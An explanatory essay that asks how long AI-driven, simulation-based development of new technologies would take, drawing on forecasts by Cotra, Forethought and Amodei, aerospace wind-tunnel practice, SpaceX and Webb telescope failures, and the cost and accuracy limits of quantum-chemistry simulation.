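# How long simulation-based development of advanced technology would take, and why estimates run short

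## The claim that simulation could replace most experiments

A simulator is a computer program that predicts how a physical system will behave. Engineers use simulators to test a wing or a bridge before building it, because simulation is usually cheaper and faster than a physical trial. According to some forecasts about advanced AI, good enough simulators would let AI systems develop new technologies almost entirely on computers, with few slow rounds of building and testing. The speed of technological progress would then depend heavily on how long it takes to develop simulators that good.

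One way to make a simulator is to solve equations that scientists already trust. To predict an eclipse, a program takes the measured positions and speeds of the Earth, Moon and Sun, uses the law of gravity to work out where each will be a short time later, and repeats the step until it reaches the date of interest. The other way is to fit a model to past data. A navigation app can estimate that a drive will take 34 minutes by using a statistical model fitted to records of many earlier journeys, without any physics of traffic. Many simulators mix the two, with equations for the parts that physicists understand and fitted numbers for the rest.

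Extrapolation means predicting results for designs or conditions unlike those used to fit or check a simulator, and new technology requires a lot of it. A navigation app, for example, will do badly on the morning a major bridge collapses, because its records contain nothing similar. Equations help because physical laws such as gravity don't change, but most simulators built on equations also contain simplifications that hold only within some range.

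Fidelity means how closely a simulator's predictions match the real system for the quantities that matter. For example, a program that predicts eclipses must get the timing right but can ignore the Moon's craters. Establishing fidelity requires both verification and validation. Verification is checking that the code solves its chosen equations correctly, which a programmer can mostly do at a desk. Validation is checking against real measurements that the equations and data describe the system well enough. A program can pass verification but fail validation if it correctly solves equations that describe the system poorly.

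When a trusted simulation runs too slowly to be useful, researchers often train a surrogate model, a fast statistical model (usually a neural network) that imitates the simulation or a body of measurements. The surrogate tends to reproduce the errors of whatever it imitates.

Simulation might replace the build-test cycle, which is one round of making a physical prototype or sample, measuring it and revising the design. The extreme case is a one-shot design, which works the first time anyone builds it, with no earlier build-test cycles.

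### What the fast forecasts assume

Isaac King, a reader of Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, made one of the strongest claims for simulation, which Lee quotes in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. Chess programs became far better than any human partly by playing against themselves. King argued that the physical world also follows rules, the laws of physics, and differs from chess mainly in having vastly more possible moves. He concluded that one could simulate the world and train a neural network on the results. The better-known forecasts of very fast progress rely on simulation much less than King does.

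Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives the shortest timetable. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her prediction that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent technologies radically faster than people could. She expects that "a year or two into this process" they would likely have near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology (proposed machines that build products by placing atoms or molecules at chosen positions). The process starts once that AI population exists. She does not discuss simulation or experiments in the quoted passage.

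Her other statements suggest that she has real laboratories in mind. In Cotra and Lee's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing humans and robots in wet-lab research (work with actual cells and chemicals) until they develop tiny self-replicating machines. She also expects future AIs to pick up new tasks by reading textbooks, trying things and experimenting efficiently. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) doubts that physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist, but this claim about adopting automation is little guide to how long invention takes. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2026, she said there was a "pretty good chance" of something like 10,000 years of progress by 2050. None of this explains the figure of a year or two. For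 that figure to hold, the AIs would need either very few experiments in sequence or very short ones, and she does not say which.

The research organisation Forethought gives simulation a specific role. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. The calculation uses a standard economic model in which each advance takes more effort than the last and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. In that model, a century of progress in ten years requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold, or roughly double every year. In Forethought's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers, or about ten million-fold over a decade.

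That first pass counts only thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, Forethought rounds the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiplies by ten, giving 10,000-fold. Even the conservative scenario clears this by a factor of a thousand. The paper offers several reasons why experiments would not hold things back further:

- High-quality simulations could often stand in for physical experiments in synthetic biology, biochemistry, materials science, robotics, the study of how drugs move through the body, and even the social sciences.
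- AI researchers could make theoretical progress and go back over existing data.
- With thinking so cheap, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research labour on choosing and analysing the most useful experiments.
- People, and later robots, could run many more experiments, often in parallel.

The weak point is the factor of ten, which Forethought introduces as an assumption. Forethought treats extra thinking as able to make up for a shortage of experiments at a fixed rate. That may be fair for research as a whole, but it cannot be right for a technology that needs twenty tests in sequence, each lasting a year and depending on the result of the one before. Those tests would take at least twenty years regardless of how much thinking was done.

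Forethought's partial answer is that the century of progress it forecasts is an average across fields. The forecast could come true with no progress in medicine or particle physics if mathematics, computer science and the simulation-heavy sciences moved fast enough. The paper expects slower gains wherever experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Averaging makes the forecast easier to defend, but someone who accepted it in full would still know very little about when a particular machine would arrive. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* places nanotechnology last of three stages, after AI-directed human labour and then fully autonomous robot factories.

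Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, relies on simulation least of all. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He stresses that this AI would be a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them in the real world, through laboratory robots or by telling people what to do, and not just a tool for analysing data.

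He bases his number on a guess about discoveries. He thinks roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of biological progress, and that most of these discoveries are new ways to measure living systems or intervene in them. He believes that many more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. His best example is CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune mechanism behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could repurpose it for general gene editing. If most discoveries are already possible and only need someone clever enough to notice them, intelligence is what limits the rate of discovery. But a few cases picked in hindsight are not enough to show whether most discoveries are like that.

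Amodei also stops at tenfold because cells and animals develop at a fixed speed and many experiments have to follow one another. He is "very skeptical" that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, since too many things, including animal experiments and new laboratory equipment, would have to go right the first time. He thinks parallel work helps a great deal, but that some minimum number of successive rounds would remain. He mentions simulation in a parenthesis, when he suggests that better animal and cell models "(or even simulations)" might cut the repetition in clinical trials. He also says that in a chaotic system, where tiny differences at the start grow rapidly, even an incredibly powerful AI could predict only marginally further ahead than today's computers.

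Some readers found this too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* complained that he seems to freeze AI at slightly above the best humans for five to ten years, and gives no reason why it should stop there. Amodei had addressed this in a footnote. He expects AI to build better AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine, because of diminishing returns to intelligence. That reply works only if experiments and data really are the limiting inputs, which is what someone would have to check, field by field. (A more radical position, that good enough reasoning makes most tests unnecessary, has its own defenders.)

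The fast view contains at least two claims. King claims that computation can replace experiments. Cotra and Amodei mostly claim that AI could choose real experiments better, run them faster and run more of them. Forethought draws on both claims. Evidence about simulators bears directly on King's claim and on part of Forethought's argument, but Amodei's forecast could still be right even if simulation turned out to be nearly useless in biology.

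### Why data might have to come first

Lee replies to King that, for many real problems, researchers must gather data before they can build a realistic simulator, so they cannot use simulation to avoid gathering it.

He grants that simulation sometimes works. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the skill carried over to a real hand and cube, with some significant caveats. The simulator only had to be good enough for that task. His example of a harder case is Waymo, the self-driving car company, which in 2021 reported 20 billion simulated miles and 20 million on real roads, a ratio of a thousand to one. Understanding AI argues that the simulator is good because of those real miles, which gave engineers something to check and correct it against.

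Rockets are the clearest example of the difficulty. Nobody can simulate a whole rocket atom by atom, so engineers have to leave things out, and they need to know how rockets fail to judge what they can safely omit. For example, fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course. An engineer who knows about sloshing can include it in the simulator, but could also just design the tank to prevent it. If the engineer has never thought of sloshing, both the simulator and the tank design will probably ignore it. The dangerous failures are the ones engineers haven't anticipated, and a simulator that includes only the failures they know about will miss them.

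This is a good argument, but it proves less than it might seem to. Sloshing obeys equations that physicists already know, so a simulator that included the liquid in full detail would show the problem even if nobody had anticipated it. More computing power therefore gives engineers some protection against what they don't know, because they can leave less out of the simulation. Lee also doesn't estimate how much data is needed. Where decades of measurements already exist, much of the collecting may be done, as Forethought's point about reusing old data implies. And he is arguing mainly against the idea that AI could far surpass human ability by practicing in a simulated world. Nothing he says rules out a simulator that cuts the number of prototypes from fifty to ten.

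In their debate, Cotra and Lee both expect that developing radically new machines would involve work in the physical world, but they disagree about how much work there would be and how long it would take, and neither offers a calculation. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find some route to such machines, but thinks it plausible that this would need a different technological paradigm and take decades.

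### Estimating one technology at a time

Hardly anyone else has offered one. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, argued in July 2026 that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but that "almost nobody" is working out how difficult particular technologies would be for such AI to develop. Economic growth figures are a poor substitute, because even a hundredfold rise in world output would not show whether brain uploading or interstellar travel had arrived.

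Epoch AI proposes a three-step procedure. The first step is to choose a technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward. The second is to set assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control. The third is to estimate how much time or what resources they would need to develop the technology. Varying the assumptions shows which ones the estimate depends on.

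Epoch AI answers the objection that such exercises are fantasy with cases where working from physics succeeded. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years ahead. Epoch AI admits that it selected these examples and that the failures might look much worse if anyone could see them all. The examples also don't match the proposal, because Tsiolkovsky showed that something was possible without showing how long it would take, and a duration is harder to derive from first principles.

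Epoch AI could name only one public example of the approach, Damon Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, which analyses solar power after human-level AI. Binder, a physicist by training and a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, asks how quickly an energy system could reproduce itself if robot labour were abundant. His central measure is the energy payback time, the time a system takes to generate as much energy as went into making it. If energy were the only constraint, a system with a payback time of T could grow at a rate of at most 1/T.

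Binder then designs the lightest system he can. Today's solar installations typically last about 25 years, and most of a panel's mass is there to help it survive decades outdoors. In an economy that keeps doubling its energy supply, panels need only last long enough to be worth replacing, so he designs for a single year. Making the system, including storage for the night and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, takes about 0.90 megajoules for each watt it supplies. One watt delivers 86,400 joules a day, so the system supplies as much energy as it took to make in a little over ten days, compared with about a year for current utility-scale silicon panels.

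Doubling time depends on more than payback, because factories take energy to build and materials spend time in furnaces and trucks. When Binder includes the energy needed to build the factories, this design can double no faster than about every 13 days. Including the time for processing and for building the plants raises that to 16 days. Across his four designs, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even with twelve days of transport delay at every link in the supply chain.

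This analysis is an impressive demonstration that one can reason carefully about a future technology, but it does not measure development time. It assumes "decades of engineering advances" and then estimates how fast the finished system could multiply. The system depends on parts that no one yet makes at scale, most notably an advanced type of solar cell with a perovskite layer, and the analysis does not estimate how many rounds of testing would make those cells reliable. It also deliberately excludes atomically precise manufacturing, the family of technologies that includes molecular nanotechnology. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, avoids the development question by estimating that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year with no further breakthroughs. Neither work estimates how long it would take to develop technologies that do need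 breakthroughs.

For a technology that someone hopes to develop mainly in simulation, that time consists of building a good enough simulator and running the remaining experiments. Suppose that without a simulator, development would take n consecutive build-test cycles, each lasting c, for a total of n × c. If a simulator takes S to build and cuts the number of cycles to m, the total becomes S + m × c. The simulator saves time only if S is less than (n − m) × c.

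Suppose a technology needs forty experimental cycles of three months each, which take ten years in total. If a very good simulator cut the forty cycles to four, the remaining experiments would take one year, so building the simulator would save time only if it took less than nine years. To meet a two-year deadline of the kind Cotra suggests, the simulator would have to be ready within one year. Running experiments in parallel can reduce the number of cycles needed, with or without a simulator, because researchers learn more from each round, but it doesn't shorten each cycle. Several technologies might also share one simulator, in which case only the first would have to wait for it.

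S, the time spent building a simulator, also includes time for experiments. Fitting a model requires measurements, and so does validating it. Where those measurements do not already exist, part of S depends on how quickly a laboratory can make them.

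## Deciding what the simulator must predict, and how accurately

How long it takes to build a simulator depends on what it must do. Nobody can say when "battery simulation" will be good enough, because predicting a battery's voltage over the next hour is very different from predicting whether it will catch fire within five years. Anyone making an estimate has to decide which quantities the simulator must predict, for what range of designs and conditions, and with how much error, and also how many physical tests will still follow.

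When simulation will be good enough for aircraft design depends on which flight conditions it must predict. Malik and Bushnell (2012), in *Role of Computational Fluid Dynamics and Wind Tunnels in Aeronautics R&D*, gathered experts' views for NASA on when simulated airflow could replace wind tunnels. The experts agreed that engineers already used simulation for most of the design work for cruising flight, where air mostly follows the surface of the wing. But cruise made up less than 20% of the aerodynamic work on a large airliner. Much of the rest concerned conditions such as flying slowly with the flaps out, when air can break away from the wing and become turbulent in ways that simulations predicted poorly. For those conditions, the experts expected engineers to need wind tunnels for at least another 20 years.

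The tolerable error varies just as widely. Early in a project, rough figures are enough. Near the end, airliner designers want to know drag to within one "count", which is 0.0001 in the drag coefficient and less than 1% of a typical airliner's drag at cruise. Even wind-tunnel measurements of the same design varied by about four counts, though. In chemistry, the tolerance can be tight because a small error in an energy can produce a large error in a reaction rate. Since a simulator that is accurate enough for one purpose may not be for another, Malik and Bushnell use a definition of validation that refers to a simulation's "intended uses".

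### Three uses for a simulator

The easiest task for a simulator is ranking candidates so that a laboratory can test the most promising ones first. Suppose ten of 1,000 candidate materials would work. If the simulator places eight of those ten in its top 100, the laboratory can find those eight with 100 tests instead of testing all 1,000 materials, even though the other 92 it tests will fail. The ranking would also stay the same if the simulator overestimated every material's strength by 30%, because all the candidates would share the error.

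Ranking can save a lot of money. Malik and Bushnell cite a RAND Corporation survey which found that screening and refining designs by simulation had helped cut wind-tunnel hours for airliners at cruise by about half. Ranking doesn't necessarily save much time, though. If the laboratory could have tested all 1,000 materials at once, testing only 100 would still take one round.

Replacing most physical tests demands more of the simulator. Engineers work through many successive revisions on a computer and build only a few of them. The simulator must get the actual numbers right, because an error at one revision carries over into the next, and months may pass before a physical test exposes it. The engineers also need to know how far to trust each prediction, so that they can run their few tests where the simulator is least accurate.

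The third use is one-shot design, in which no later test can catch a mistake. The simulator has to reveal every fault that would stop the machine from working, including faults that appear only when the parts operate together. A program that is excellent for ranking might still be useless for one-shot design.

### Why engineers keep a few tests

Malik and Bushnell describe four stages by which simulation enters engineering:

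1. Engineers use simulation to explore conditions where they expect trouble, but it is often not part of normal product development.
2. Simulation adds detail to test results, and the wind tunnel remains the main source of data.
3. Simulation becomes the main source. Engineers keep the wind tunnel as an independent check, and by the end of this stage they run only a few tests, fairly late in the project.
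4. Engineers abandon the wind tunnel and rely on simulation alone.

These stages apply to one kind of test at a time, so an aircraft can be at stage 3 for cruise and stage 2 for most other conditions.

The experts expected a long stay at stage 3 unless a government forced the move to stage 4 by closing wind tunnels. Progress through the first three stages is gradual and easy to reverse, because a team that gets disappointing simulation results can book more tests. Stage 4 removes that option. Managers would accept it only if simulation were clearly better in at least one of quality, schedule, cost and risk, with no offsetting weakness in the others. Risk is the hardest, because managers fear unknown problems most, and a second source of data protects against them. Tolerance for risk also differs between projects. Malik and Bushnell expected some military programmes to reach stage 4 before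 commercial ones, and noted that a few military projects had already fixed an aircraft's outer shape using simulation alone.

Some of this is institutional caution, which an AI-run project might not share, but any project would benefit from an independent check. If a simulator and a wind tunnel each miss 5% of serious flaws, independently of each other, only about one flaw in 400 gets past both. Running the simulator twice doesn't help in this way, because it will make the same mistake again.

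Even stage 4, which drops the wind tunnel, falls short of one-shot design because it still needs flight tests. Airliner manufacturers come close, but with the help of 500,000 to 1,000,000 wind-tunnel data points. They generally no longer build prototypes of large aircraft, and they expect a new model to enter service within a year of its first flight. The experts' trust in simulation had grown since the 1960s, and it kept growing. Spalart, in *On the role and challenges of cfd in the aerospace*, describes the relative standing of simulation and wind tunnels as "slowly shifting".

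### How small errors add up

Suppose a design has 50 steps, all of which must work, and a simulator predicts each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole design has about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of working when first built.

If the team learns nothing from its failures, and each attempt is a fresh design with the same 8% chance of success, it will need about 13 attempts on average (1 divided by 0.077). Real teams learn from failure. Suppose each failed attempt reveals one fault, which the team then fixes for good. Such a design contains 2.5 faults on average (5% of 50), so the team will average 2.5 failures before it succeeds, or 3.5 attempts in all. The table gives the same calculation for better simulators.

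| Chance that each step is predicted correctly | Chance that the design works first time | Average attempts if failures teach nothing | Average attempts if each failure reveals one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 13 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 61% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 1.05 | 1.05 |

When developers can learn from failures, a near-perfect simulator loses much of its benefit. Raising per-step accuracy from 95% to 99% saves two attempts on average. If each attempt takes three months, a single project saves time only if the improvement takes less than six months to achieve. A design that must work the first time needs 99.9% accuracy at every step for a 95% chance of success. Larger machines need even higher accuracy, because 99.9% accuracy over 1,000 steps gives only a 37% chance of working the first time.

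How much engineers learn from a failed flight depends on when the failure happens. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed within seconds on its first flight, which left the later phases of flight untested. The second flight, in 2007, got much further. Spaceflight Now reported that the company's review found eight anomalies, only one of which had kept the rocket from reaching orbit.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Often that is false, because the same wrong equation or badly measured number affects many steps. If each step is still 95% accurate, shared errors make a one-shot success more likely, because the errors are concentrated in fewer designs. If all 50 predictions are right or wrong together, the chance of success is 95%. Shared errors are more dangerous in designs that rely on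 backups, since one cause can disable both the main part and its backup. The calculation also assumes that the list of steps is complete, but the list may leave out interference between parts that each work alone.

The same arithmetic applies to the James Webb Space Telescope, which launched in December 2021 and had to unfold in space. According to Many Worlds' *The Many Ways The James Webb Space Telescope Could Fail* (2021), it had 344 single points of failure (steps that each had to work for the mission to succeed), about three times as many as a Mars landing. The unfolding depended on 178 release devices, all of which worked. Kalia, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms*, give each device a reliability of about 0.9994 to 0.9996. If failures were independent, the chance that all 178 would work was roughly 90% to 93%.

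But physical tests led to changes in Webb. One release device failed in ground testing in 2019, and its manufacturer redesigned it. Leitner and Hyde, two NASA engineers who assessed the telescope's risks before launch, write that every test of unfolding its sunshield produced an unexpected response that required a correction or improvement. The reliability figures also depended on physical evidence. Kalia and colleagues explain that the supplier's original estimate had used neither field data nor test data, and NASA's team had to work out new figures.

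### Failures outside the model

A simulator's accuracy usually falls as designs become less familiar, although these calculations treat it as fixed. Interpolation, or predicting results for cases between those already measured, is usually much safer than extrapolation, or predicting beyond them. Engineers who have tested beams 10 and 20 centimetres thick interpolate when they predict how a 15-centimetre beam will behave. But interpolation can fail when a system's behaviour changes abruptly between two measured points, as when air breaks away from a wing. A machine with dozens of adjustable features can also resemble past machines in almost every respect but lie outside the tested range in one that matters.

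SpaceX ran into this on Falcon 1's third flight, in August 2008. The rocket had a new engine, and a little fuel left in its cooling channels kept producing thrust after shutdown. In a statement that SatNews (2008) published, Elon Musk said that the pressure in the engine was then only about 10 pounds per square inch. The effect was barely noticeable on the test stand, where the surrounding air is at 14.5, but in the vacuum of space it pushed the first stage into the second just after they separated. A very slightly longer delay before separation would have saved the mission.

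The second flight is even closer to Lee's example of a rocket whose designers overlook fuel sloshing. *Falcon I flight* (Bergin, 2007) reports, however, that SpaceX had simulated sloshing and concluded that the steering system would damp it out. The simulations did not include a collision between the stages. In flight, the first stage was turning at about 2.5 degrees per second at separation, five times the expected maximum, and it struck the second stage's engine nozzle. The second stage swung hard to get back on course, which set the liquid oxygen sloshing. The sloshing and the steering then reinforced each other until the engine shut down early.

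This supports Lee, because knowing about a failure mode did not tell the engineers what might trigger it. Musk traced the fast rotation to not knowing how the engine's thrust would die away in flight. A partial remedy, given plenty of computing power, could be to vary that thrust in simulation far beyond the expected range and find the smallest change that would cause a collision. This would work only if the engineers had thought to include the thrust and the possibility of contact in the simulation.

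In an exchange with Lee in the comments at Understanding AI, a reader agreed that a superintelligence would still need outside data for its simulations. The reader thought the real disagreement was over how much better those simulations would be than human ones.

### Designing for predictability

Engineers can also make simulation easier by choosing designs that are easy to predict, for example by adding a safety margin. In a passage quoted by the website Farnam Street, K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who first proposed molecular nanotechnology in a scientific journal, considers predictions that might be wrong by as much as 10% for unknown reasons. Explaining the error could be hard for a scientist, but an engineer can add a 50% margin and carry on.

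Another way is to keep the system within conditions where simple models work. Rocket builders put baffles (plates that obstruct the movement of liquid) inside fuel tanks. Hall (2015), in *Use of Higher Fidelity Slosh Models to Reduce Conservatism in Launch Vehicle*, explains that baffles keep sloshing small enough for engineers to treat the liquid as a weight on a spring. That approximation fails for larger movements. Falcon 1's second stage had no baffles on its second flight, and SpaceX added them afterwards. But baffles are heavy, so designers are under pressure to remove them.

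*Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) applied this idea to proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. Chemists at the time could not predict how natural proteins fold. Drexler argued that engineers didn't need to, because they could choose to make proteins that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10<sup>1300</sup> possible sequences. Even if only one in 10<sup>700</sup> folded predictably, engineers would have 10<sup>600</sup> to choose from. He also argued that natural proteins are an unusually hard test, because evolution selects for proteins that work, whether or not their folding is easy to predict.

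That argument greatly weakens the claim that a simulator must handle everything in nature before it is useful for design. But it does not show that engineers can recognise the predictable cases, or that those cases include a machine that can do the required task. Learning which features make a protein fold reliably may take many experiments.

Designing for predictability works best when engineers know roughly how large their errors could be, when erring in one direction is safe, and when the product can tolerate extra weight or lost performance. A bridge usually meets these conditions because its builders can add steel, but a part that must fit exactly does not, since making it too large is as bad as making it too small. Margins also give little protection against a failure that nobody has considered. The Webb team built in margins for stray light and temperature, yet one of the main risks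 that Leitner and Hyde identified before launch was an interaction that the team's models had missed or represented poorly.

Drexler wrote that engineers need to understand only enough proteins to produce useful systems "in a reasonable number of attempts". He expected successful designs to accumulate even if most attempts failed.

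## Estimating the computation: molecules and materials

Once a team has decided what its simulator must predict, it can estimate how much computing the prediction will take. Chemistry is a good field for such an estimate because physicists have known its governing equation, the Schrödinger equation, since 1926. The equation describes how electrons behave, and electrons hold atoms together, so solving it would in principle give a molecule's shape, strength, colour and possible reactions. The remaining problem is finding a way to solve it.

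Electrons repel one another, so a program can't calculate each one's likely position separately and must instead store a number for every combination of positions. Suppose it divides space into ten points in each direction. One electron then has 1,000 possible positions, and two electrons have a million combinations. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them and therefore 10<sup>84</sup> combinations. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so no computer could store that many numbers. Cleverer exact methods need far fewer, but Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* that the computation these methods require still grows exponentially with the number of electrons.

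### Trading accuracy for speed

Chemists therefore solve easier equations that give nearly the same answer. The most popular approach, density functional theory (DFT), replaces the combinations with the electron density, a single quantity at each point in space. According to *Are Neural Scaling Laws Leading Quantum Chemistry Astray?* (Lee and Dieng, 2025), the computation DFT requires grows at least as fast as N³, where N is the number of electrons. For more accurate "hybrid" versions of DFT, it grows as about N⁴. Coupled cluster, or CCSD(T), is much more accurate for ordinary molecules. It adds corrections for the way pairs and triples of electrons avoid one another, and the computation grows as N⁷.

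Suppose each method takes one minute on a molecule with ten electrons, such as water. This favors the more computationally demanding methods, which would actually be slower than the others even at this size. The table shows how long each method would take on a molecule ten times larger. The estimate for exact solution is optimistic because it assumes that each extra electron only doubles the work.

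| Method | Growth in cost | Cost of a tenfold larger molecule | Time, starting from one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper forms of DFT | N<sup>3</sup> | 1,000 times more | 17 hours |
| Hybrid DFT | N<sup>4</sup> | 10,000 times more | 1 week |
| CCSD(T) | N<sup>7</sup> | 10 million times more | 19 years |
| Exact solution | 2<sup>N</sup> | about 10<sup>27</sup> times more | over 10<sup>21</sup> years |

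These growth rates can make a task look harder than it is. Distant electrons barely affect one another, so programs can skip most of the corrections between them. In 2013 chemists used a shortcut of this kind to run a coupled-cluster calculation on a whole small protein of 644 atoms. The seventh-power rule would have made that calculation seem completely infeasible, so a forecast based on it would have been much too pessimistic. These shortcuts lose some accuracy, though, and they work less well when distant electrons affect one another strongly.

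### What a small error does

Chemists usually aim for errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), which they call chemical accuracy. That is roughly 1% of the energy needed to break a typical carbon-carbon bond, but even an error this small can substantially change the predicted rate of a reaction.

Molecules must get over an energy barrier to react. The reaction rate is proportional to e<sup>−E/RT</sup>, where E is the height of the barrier, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature RT is about 0.59 kcal/mol. If a simulator gets the barrier wrong by d, its predicted rate is wrong by a factor of e<sup>d/RT</sup>. An error of 1 kcal/mol therefore changes the predicted rate by a factor of e<sup>1.69</sup>, or about 5.4.

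DFT is exact in principle, and its errors come from approximating one part of the energy, the exchange-correlation functional. Nobody knows its exact formula, so chemists choose from hundreds of approximations. Luise and colleagues compared several on a standard set of reaction barriers. The last column of the table gives the factor by which each average error would change the calculated reaction rate.

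| Approximation | Type | Average error in the barrier (kcal/mol) | Effect on the rate at room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| revPBE | cheaper DFT | 7.84 | 560,000-fold |
| r²SCAN | cheaper DFT | 7.01 | 140,000-fold |
| B3LYP | hybrid DFT | 5.10 | 5,500-fold |
| ωB97M-V | hybrid DFT | 1.33 | 9-fold |

A program with errors this large can still rank similar reactions, because approximations that need less computation tend to underestimate their energy barriers by similar amounts. But we can't rely on the errors cancelling when we need the actual rate, or need to know which of two very different reactions will be faster. A machine that builds products atom by atom would have to produce the wanted reaction and avoid unwanted ones at every step.

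### The time-scale problem

A barrier describes only one event, so researchers use molecular dynamics to see how a whole material or a protein behaves. This method computes the forces on all the atoms, moves the atoms over a short time step and repeats. Each step has to be about one femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), because bonded atoms vibrate back and forth in around ten femtoseconds. Many events of practical interest take a millisecond or longer, and simulating one millisecond takes about 10<sup>12</sup> steps.

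If DFT could calculate the forces in one second per step, simulating a millisecond would take about 32,000 years. *Prediction and Experimental Verification of Electrolyte Solvation Structure* (Kumar, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that neural networks trained to imitate DFT are more than 10,000 times faster, which would cut the 32,000 years to about three. Simulating a full second would still take about 3,000 years.

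Extra processors can share the work within a step, which makes it practical to simulate larger systems, but each step has to wait for the one before. This limits how much buying more computers helps. The company D. E. Shaw Research built a special-purpose computer, Anton, largely to get through the steps faster. In 2010 its researchers reported the first simulation to cover a millisecond of a protein's motion. They used simple fitted formulas for the forces, which take far less computation than DFT but cannot normally describe bonds breaking.

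Kumar and colleagues ran into this problem when they simulated liquids for sodium batteries. At −20 °C, no positive and negative ions paired up in the simulation. The researchers thought pairing was probably just too rare to show up in the time they had simulated.

A program can avoid the wait by pushing the atoms over a barrier and correcting for the push afterwards, or by searching directly for the top of the barrier (the transition state) and putting its height into the rate formula. Such searches are now fairly reliable for small molecules. *Reliable and Efficient Automated Transition-State Searches*, a 2026 comparison of machine-learned potentials, reports an average success rate of 91.8% for four models trained on Meta's recent molecular data, against 84.5% for the other models. However, these methods generally need someone to specify which reaction or movement to look for, so they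 are weakest at finding surprises, such as a side reaction nobody has thought of. Lee found the same weakness in rocket simulators.

### Waiting for faster computers

When a calculation is too expensive today, the simplest forecast is to wait for hardware to catch up:

waiting time = log<sub>2</sub>(computing needed ÷ computing available) × doubling time

Suppose the computing a laboratory can afford doubles every two years. Running CCSD(T) on a molecule ten times larger than the laboratory can manage now would take ten million times more computing, which is just over 23 doublings, or roughly 47 years. With the less demanding forms of DFT, the same increase in size would take ten doublings, or 20 years. With an exact method that needs twice as much computing for each added electron, the laboratory could add one electron every two years.

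Spending 1,000 times more on computers provides ten doublings of computing power, which would otherwise take 20 years in this example. An AI-run economy with enormous numbers of chips might therefore overcome some of these obstacles quickly. It would gain little where the computation required grows exponentially, because the same thousandfold increase in spending would let a simulation include only ten more electrons.

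The formula assumes that more computing leads to a good enough answer, which is false when the error comes from the approximation. A faster computer running revPBE will get the same barrier, with the same 8 kcal/mol error, in less time. The laboratory could use its extra computing to run a better method, and the formula then works again, provided that such a method exists and someone knows how much computing it needs. Otherwise the wait depends on when somebody invents a better approximation, which can't be predicted from a doubling time. Luise and colleagues note that chemists have spent more than 60 years looking for a general-purpose functional with chemical accuracy.

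### Learning the missing term

Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, think the way to shorten this search is to stop writing the formula by hand. Their functional, Skala, is a neural network that estimates the missing term from the electron density and a few related quantities. It has about 385,000 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by the standards of modern AI. The training data were harder to produce. The team assembled about 400,000 highly accurate energy differences, most of which it computed itself with methods comparable to CCSD(T). These methods are practical only for small molecules, so the team hopes that a network trained on small molecules will give accurate results for larger ones.

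On GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemistry problems, Skala has a weighted average error of 2.8 kcal/mol, against 3.2 for ωB97M-V, the best of the hybrids in the comparison. The team removed molecules that appear in the test from the training data. On a graphics processor, Skala needs little more computing than the less demanding forms of DFT, while hybrids need three to six times as much as Skala for this part of the calculation. Skala reaches chemical accuracy on the energy needed to separate ordinary small molecules into atoms, with an average error of 0.92 kcal/mol. On the reaction barriers in the table above, its average error is 1.75 kcal/mol, slightly worse than that of ωB97M-V. An error of that size makes the calculated rate wrong by a factor of 19.

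That is a real advance, because with hand-written formulas chemists could get more accuracy only by using more computing time. It also shows that the work has moved to finding and filling gaps in the training data. When the team trained Skala only on molecules at rest and on reaction paths, it predicted molecular shapes no better than a functional that needs little computing time. The researchers then generated about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules, computed their energies and retrained Skala, after which its shapes matched or beat those from the best hybrids. The fix was straightforward, but someone had to test the predicted shapes first to find the problem.

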